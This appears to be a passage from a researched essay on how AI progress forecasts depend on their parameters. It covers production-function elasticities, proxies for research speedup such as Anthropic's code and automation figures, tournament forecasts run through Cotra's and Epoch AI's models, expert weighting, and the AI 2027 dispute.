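The third question makes the first two easier to interpret. Suppose a manager says that doubling either input alone would make progress 1.25 times as fast. If she says doubling both would make it 1.56 times as fast, the two gains multiply (1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56), and her answers fit a Cobb-Douglas function in which all research effort has diminishing returns, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. If she says doubling both would double progress, each input alone achieves little because the other is scarce. Her answers then fit a CES function with p at about −2.25, in which even unlimited labour would raise output by only 36 per cent.

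A modeller can therefore look for a bottleneck by multiplying the first two answers and comparing the product with the third. When doubling both inputs doubles output and the two inputs have equal weights, the CES function predicts:

| p | Either input doubled | Product of the two gains | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 1.88 | 2 |
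| −1 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 |

The answers in the second column differ by less than 0.15, and managers are likely to round theirs, for example to "40 per cent more". A manager who answers 1.4 to both of the first two questions could mean anything from 1.35 to 1.45, which covers most of the table. Averaging over many managers would reduce rounding errors but not errors from a belief they all share, such as the common complaint that there are never enough chips.

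Budgets provide a partial check on the answers. If a company spends sensibly, the elasticity of its research output with respect to labour should be close to labour's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. In a Cobb-Douglas function, that share implies that doubling the number of researchers would raise output by about 26 per cent. If managers consistently said 60 per cent, either they would be wrong or their companies would be hiring too few researchers.

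Even if the answers are accurate, applying them to a laboratory with hundreds of times the labour requires trusting that the equation holds at that scale. The same was true of the earlier question about doubling a research team.

### Six years of progress in two

In the pilot study from August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to turn "AI progress becomes three times faster" into something observable by asking about growth in effective compute. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years.

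The 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters gave these medians:

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The second row is closer to a parameter, because participants estimated how progress would respond to a fixed level of AI capability. The two groups nearly agree there, which suggests that they disagree mainly about whether AI will become that capable. But they didn't agree under every condition. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were far more sceptical. The study had 18 participants, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger study.

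A modeller also can't use 20 per cent as the probability that the research speedup multiplier exceeds 3, because effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more spending on chips. Participants thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. If each source contributes half of the growth and physical compute keeps its old pace, total growth triples only if algorithmic progress becomes five times as fast. The 20 per cent would then apply to a multiplier of about 5 for algorithmic progress.

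The main difficulty was deciding when two models are equally capable. Effective compute measures how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a later model if they had used the older algorithms and had about three months to adapt them. But nobody will train an old design with a million times its original compute, so someone has to judge how well it would have performed.

Benchmarks can't settle the comparison when the models are far apart in ability, because any one test may be too hard for the older model or too easy for the newer one. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but that method doesn't capture gains from later stages of training, such as those that produce reasoning models. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the relative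 economic value of the two models.

The question was much more precise than "three times faster", but its answer would still depend on a panel that doesn't exist, so participants had to predict both what would happen and how experts would assess it. Their written explanations suggested that some of them still understood the concepts differently. A composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would remove the need for a panel, but it would measure only what its benchmarks cover.

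### Code, budgets and the share of research that Claude leads

Companies can also use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a parameter nobody can measure directly. A good proxy would rise and fall with the research speedup multiplier, but the proxies that AI companies publish have risen much faster than the companies' overall progress.

Lines of merged code per engineer are the clearest example. At Anthropic, they rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If the pace has less than doubled, each one per cent increase in code has gone with an increase of less than a third of a per cent in the pace (ln 2/ln 8). METR's higher estimate, about twice the earlier pace, is also far below an eightfold rise.

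Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads". Suppose Claude leads a quarter of the work and this takes none of the staff's time. If the other three quarters take as long as before, the labour speedup is 1/0.75, or 1.33. With a labour exponent of 0.5, progress would be about 1.15 times as fast. If Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started, the gain is smaller. The share can also understate AI's effect, because it wouldn't change if Claude doubled the speed of the work that people lead.

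A given increase in that share adds more speed when the share is already high. By the same formula, going from 10 to 20 per cent raises the labour speedup from 1.11 to 1.25, but going from 80 to 90 per cent raises it from 5 to 10. A steady rise in the index could therefore accompany almost no acceleration for a long time and then a great deal, unless a shortage of chips prevented the later acceleration.

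The growth in OpenAI's compute for coding with AI is a different sort of proxy because it measures an input. It is good evidence that OpenAI considers this use of chips worthwhile, but a very small share could grow 100-fold and still be small. The growth also doesn't show how much research the company gets from this compute.

Another proxy concerns research taste, which many researchers expect to be the main obstacle to automation. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This proxy is closer to the disputed part of the multiplier than lines of code are. But the 64 per cent doesn't measure how much a company gains from the better decisions, which might each save an hour or months of experiments.

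Proxies are likely to rise faster than the parameter while AI is better at some parts of research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which training depends on two algorithms and AI improves only one. If each algorithm uses half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55 per cent of its old level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8 times. Even a perfect version of that algorithm could only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Work that is easy to check is also easy to count, so companies that report what they can count will tend to report the parts of their research that AI has improved most.

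## Comparing parameter-based forecasts with direct forecasts

People who supply the numbers for a model don't always believe the date it produces. A forecaster might enter her own values for spending, hardware and algorithms, get a date in the 2060s, and still think it far too early. In that case, the model, some of her inputs or her direct forecast must be wrong.

### A tournament's numbers in two models

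In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity over several months. They worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. Three of the questions were about quantities that also appear in models of AI progress: the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computing, and the efficiency of training an image classifier.

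Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model in place of Cotra's own values:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
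| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

A cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million by 2050. With these inputs, the median date for transformative AI was about 2090. Cotra's own median date was 2050 as of 2020 and 2040 as of 2022.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, did the same with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from the way language models improve with scale instead of from brains. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the median date was 2036. The tournament's inputs moved it to 2065 for superforecasters and 2052 for experts. A survey at the end of the tournament had also asked participants directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070:

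| Source of the forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Cotra's model with their inputs | about 35% | – |
| Their direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

The gap remains when the same people answer both sets of questions. When Hadshar used only the inputs of forecasters who also answered the survey, the Direct Approach model gave about 54 and 64 per cent.

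In both models, different assumptions about spending growth contributed most to the gap between the tournament's dates and the modellers'. Epoch AI had extrapolated the historical trend and assumed growth of 34 to 91 per cent a year. Hadshar reports ranges of 6.4 to 11 per cent for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5 per cent for experts. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years, that text data was running out, or that companies had been spending to show off and would soon become more sensible.

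The forecast of algorithmic progress moved the two models' dates in opposite directions because it replaced a different value in each. It had the requirement halving every 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra assumed, so it made her model's date earlier. Epoch AI had estimated from historical data that the requirement halved every nine months, so the same forecast made the Direct Approach date later.

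Hadshar lists several reasons for caution. The tournament had no question about the amount of compute needed to train transformative AI, which strongly affects Cotra's result, so that number still came from the modellers. The forecasts only approximately matched the other inputs. For example, forecasters had estimated the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. They had also forecast efficiency at classifying images, which may improve faster than efficiency at training a general system. The forecasters would probably have rejected both models' assumptions, judging by their comments during the tournament.

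### Three explanations for the gap

If the models are wrong, the error could be in how they get from compute to economic effects. The survey defined transformative AI as growth that raises world output in some year more than 15 per cent above the highest previous year's. Both models estimate when developers could afford to train a sufficiently capable system. Someone could accept that date and still expect regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of robots to hold back growth.

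We can estimate how strong these doubts would have to be by assuming that transformative AI can't arrive before the required compute is affordable, and by treating the medians as one person's beliefs. A superforecaster who accepts the Direct Approach figure of 53 per cent but gives transformative AI a 3.75 per cent probability must think that affordable compute has only a 7 per cent chance of leading to such growth by 2070. For the experts, the equivalent chance is 25 per cent.

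The definition accounts for part of this difference. The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave it a 13 per cent chance by 2070 and experts gave it 25 per cent. These answers are closer to the models' results, but they still imply serious doubt that the estimated compute would be enough.

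Some of the inputs were wrong. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had cost about $50 million by August 2022, so the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra came fairly close on spending and hardware prices, though not on algorithmic progress. But better inputs would widen the gap between the models' dates and the forecasters' direct answers, because faster growth in spending and efficiency makes the models' dates earlier. Among the inputs, only an error in the compute requirement could close the gap, and nobody had asked the forecasters about that.

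The direct forecasts also have problems. Experts gave a median probability of 16 per cent to growth above 15 per cent by 2070, but only 10 per cent to the same event by 2100. If each expert had answered consistently, the median for 2100 could not have been lower, because an event that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. In the main part of the tournament, the experts who later took the survey had put the 2100 probability at 16.9 per cent. Similarly, about 38 per cent of superforecasters agreed that artificial general intelligence would arise by the end of 2072, but only about 26 per cent had given it at least a 50 per cent chance of arising by 2070, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain.

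These inconsistencies are small compared with the gap between 3.75 and 53 per cent, so they don't explain it. But they mean a modeller can't treat the direct answers as a fixed standard and adjust the model to match them.

### Forecasts that have since resolved

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three on language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and domain experts 24.6 per cent.

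This counts against the direct forecasts, since people who expected too little of AI by 2025 may also expect too little by 2070. But mathematics contests and economic growth are very different outcomes, so the superforecasters could have underestimated what AI would be able to do and still be right that the economy will respond slowly.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in energy technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Adjusting for the error in their AI forecasts would therefore have made their energy forecasts worse.

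The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either algorithm. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

Extending a trend is about the simplest possible model, with a single parameter that comes from data. Its success suggests that forecasters should need a good reason to depart from a measured growth rate, as the tournament's participants did by expecting spending to slow so sharply. The comparison doesn't support elaborate models, though. It also favoured simple rules, because many of the resolved questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. And extending a trend can't predict how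 research would respond to a 900-fold increase in labour.

### Economists who don't follow the formula

Economists have studied the same mismatch with a much simpler equation. The social discount rate determines how much weight a government gives to future costs and benefits. At a rate of 2 per cent a year, a benefit of $102 next year counts the same as $100 today. A standard formula, the simple Ramsey rule, builds the rate from three components:

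rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, or how much less people's wellbeing counts merely because they live later.

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked academics who had published on discounting for each component of the discount rate and, separately, for the rate they would recommend to an international organisation. Of the 627 people they approached, 185 gave numbers.

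| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.10% | 0.50% |
| Value lost as consumption rises (η) | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Growth (g) | 1.70% | 1.60% |
| Rate from each expert's own components | 3.48% | 3% |
| Rate the experts recommended | 2.27% | 2% |

Most experts recommended a discount rate different from the one the formula gave. The two means differ by about 1.2 percentage points, and discounting compounds that difference. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $10.60 today at 2.27 per cent and $3.30 at 3.48 per cent.

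If the experts had followed the rule, a one-percentage-point rise in δ would have gone with a one-point rise in the recommended rate, with the other components unchanged. The actual rise was about a third of a point. For a one-point rise in the product of η and g, it was about a tenth of a point.

Many experts seem to have departed from the simple rule because it omits things they care about, not because they made arithmetic errors. The rule assumes that the future growth rate is known. When growth is uncertain, a cautious planner saves more in case of bad outcomes, which lowers the discount rate. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that this effect averages about one percentage point worldwide, enough to close most of the gap between the mean rate implied by the rule and the mean rate experts recommended. Experts who raised uncertainty in their comments recommended rates 0.69 percentage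 points lower than the others did, and those who raised environmental scarcity recommended rates 0.97 points lower.

The table also shows that group medians can hide disagreement between individual experts' answers and the formula. Putting the median components into the formula gives 0.5 + 1 × 1.6, or 2.1 per cent, almost exactly the median recommendation. An analyst with only the medians would conclude that the experts follow the rule, although most of them don't. Hadshar also had to use group medians, so nobody knows how many of the tournament's forecasters disagreed with the models' results, or by how much.

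The experts also agreed more about the result than about its components. More than three-quarters found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable. In a pilot study on AI by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, participants agreed more closely on one conditional forecast than on the overall one. We therefore can't assume that experts will always agree more on parameters than on outcomes, or the reverse.

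The parallel is limited because the date of an AI milestone is a fact, while a discount rate is partly an ethical choice, so no future event will show whether the formula or the recommendation was right. An expert whose inputs imply 2065 while she expects 2100 has at least one belief to change. The obvious remedy is to show each expert the date her inputs imply and ask what she would revise. If she changes an input, the modeller has a better estimate of her view. If she keeps all her inputs and rejects the date, she can say which part of the model she doesn't believe, which may be more useful than another parameter estimate.

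### Weighting experts by their accuracy

When experts disagree, a modeller can use Roger Cooke's "classical model" to decide how much each expert's answers should count, based on a test. Alongside the real questions, experts answer "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each seed question, they give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values should fall into them, in that order.

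Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. With N seed questions, where s is the share of true values in an interval and p is the share that should be there, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and finds the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a result at least this large by chance. That probability is her calibration score. A second score, for information, is higher when her ranges are narrower. Multiplying the two gives her weight, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight at all.

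Here are three invented experts who answered 20 seed questions. The information scores are also invented.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 51% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Carla | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.6% |

Ben is slightly overconfident, but his narrower ranges make up for most of it. Carla's 90 per cent ranges contain only 12 of the 20 true values. Her ranges are the narrowest, but this barely helps her because calibration dominates the formula. With a cut-off of 0.05, she would have no influence.

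Cooke compared ways of combining experts' judgments in 33 professional studies done since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to invasive carp. He tested weighting experts by performance against weighting them equally and against a rule based on harmonic means.

The harmonic rule gave slightly narrower ranges than performance weights, but its probabilities were much less accurate. In 18 of the 33 studies, a statistical test at the 5 per cent level would have rejected the harmonic rule's probabilities. Equal weights were also more accurate than the harmonic rule, but gave wider ranges.

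This comparison favors performance weights because it scores them on the same seed questions used to set them. A fairer test would set the weights on some questions and score the result on others. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) concludes from the wider evidence that equal weights often do well for central estimates, while performance weights do better for measuring uncertainty. It also acknowledges that some specialists reject the method.

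For AI parameters, the main difficulty is finding suitable seed questions. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the same field that resolve soon after the experts answer. Past results that the experts don't know, or predictions from a neighbouring field, are reasonable substitutes, and past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. In one study, analysts wanted to know how a parasite affects a species of oyster, but nobody had data on that pairing, so they tested the experts on the same parasite in another oyster species and on a related parasite in the same oyster species.

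The closest equivalents for research multipliers would be AI companies' unpublished results, such as how much a team slowed down when it lost half its chips. Experts could also predict the results of productivity trials before publication. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast METR's 2025 trial answered one such question, and did badly. One question isn't enough to set experts' weights, and even ten may not be. If Carla had answered only ten questions with the same proportions of hits and misses, her calibration score would have been 0.10 and she would have passed the cut-off.

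None of these questions closely resembles one about a laboratory with 900 times the labour. Hanea and Nane warn that researchers don't yet know how well experts can apply their knowledge in neighbouring fields. They also see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. In two studies, experts who did better at estimating single quantities did worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. An elasticity describes such a dependence, so weighting experts by their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores could favour those who are worse at estimating elasticities.

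The tournament gives another reason to expect little from reweighting. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so giving accurate forecasters more weight would hardly have changed the group's answer. They may still be better at judging long-term risks, but those questions are still open.

### The dispute over AI 2027's guesses

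Because experts' accuracy on these parameters is so hard to test, people disagree about whether to publish forecasts that depend on them. The best-known dispute is over AI 2027. Besides the research multipliers, the project includes a forecast of when AI will become a superhuman coder. Part of that forecast extrapolates the growth in AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

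Critics objected that many of the inputs were intuitions nobody else could reproduce, and that pages of figures could persuade readers who had no way to judge them. One critic changed the code and concluded that the date depended almost entirely on two assumptions: that AI would speed up AI research along the way, and that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. He thought the forecast should present these assumptions at the front, not in an appendix.

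A simple calculation shows how an assumption like the second can dominate. Suppose the first doubling takes five months (an invented number):

| Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 5 | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 32.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 43.9 |
| 40 | 200 | 49.3 |

In the right-hand column, the total can never exceed 50 months. Going from 10 doublings to 40 makes the target about a billion times longer but adds less than 17 months. A modeller using this equation could therefore spend weeks estimating how capable a superhuman coder has to be and barely change the forecast date.

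The same critic accused the team of counting evidence twice. Time horizons had recently grown faster, and if AI's help with research caused the acceleration, it can't also be evidence for a separate tendency to speed up. The team replied that the two effects are distinct and that each has some support. Both effects can exist, but the critic's objection is valid unless other evidence distinguishes them.

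The team defended its approach by arguing that forecasting advanced AI is important and that nobody can include all the relevant factors without some intuitive estimates. They said that publishing those estimates in a model makes the reasoning more transparent than giving a date with a vague justification. They accepted that more tests and a better structure would have improved the work, but thought the conclusions would have been similar. The critic, who had run some of those tests, disagreed.

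Another critic accepted intuitive estimates but objected to how modellers report them. He argued that a forecaster who can't say whether a parameter's median should be 40 or 50 should try every value in between and report the range of results. Giving the parameter a wide distribution is different, because the distribution still has one median and produces one median date. An opponent replied that a range of probabilities isn't a probability, and that the proposal amounts to refusing to give a median.

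Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' median inputs and got a median date of about 2090. She also ran it with the most aggressive and most conservative inputs consistent with the uncertainty about those medians, which gave median dates of about 2065 and after 2100, respectively. A range from about 2065 to after 2100 is less convenient than a single date of 2090, but it more fairly reflects what the inputs support. A planner who needs a single number can still choose one and explain the choice.

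The AI 2027 team is right that a date given without a model also depends on guesses. Nobody can check those guesses for double counting. Critics found the dominant assumptions in the team's model because the team had published its code, which is good evidence for the claim about transparency but not for the accuracy of the guesses. The team pointed out that intelligence analysts and superforecasters often use intuition successfully, but they learn from questions that resolve, and no one has had that kind of feedback on research multipliers or superhuman coders.

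The critics show that the forecast is more precise than its evidence supports, but not that a direct forecast would be more accurate. The critic who tested the code was fine with publishing such models as exercises but objected to the presentation. His objection seems justified, because publishing a guess opens it to scrutiny only if readers can tell that the result depends on it.

### What sensitivity analysis adds

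Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. It is mainly useful for showing which guesses deserve attention. Hadshar found, for example, that the current cost of training hardly affects the Direct Approach's dates, so the superforecasters' error about GPT-4 mattered far less than their forecast of growth.

The usual method of changing one input while leaving the others at their defaults can mislead. In the CES function with equal weights, fixed compute and p at −1, for example, a 9,000-fold increase in labour raises research output hardly more than a 900-fold increase. An analyst who left p at −1 would conclude that the amount of AI labour doesn't matter, but if p is 0, the larger increase raises output about three times as much as the smaller one. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed review of Davidson's model, therefore asks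 for the effect of each parameter averaged over many values of the others, and for the combined effects of pairs.

Changing the inputs also can't reveal that the equation is wrong. Davidson's model multiplies computing power by software efficiency, so a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale. The reviewer cited an experiment in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew as training runs got larger. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, Davidson's equation would understate the gain from that one design change by a factor of about 150. The reviewer expected real progress to differ substantially from the model, and compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity.

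Testing the equation and the inputs together requires comparing forecasts with actual events. The reviewer suggests starting Davidson's model in 2012 and comparing its results with the following decade, though Davidson probably chose some parameters with that decade in mind. A better test would be to find the model's earliest surprising prediction and wait to see whether it comes true. Sarma and colleagues want people outside the organisations that build influential models to routinely attack the models' core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive.
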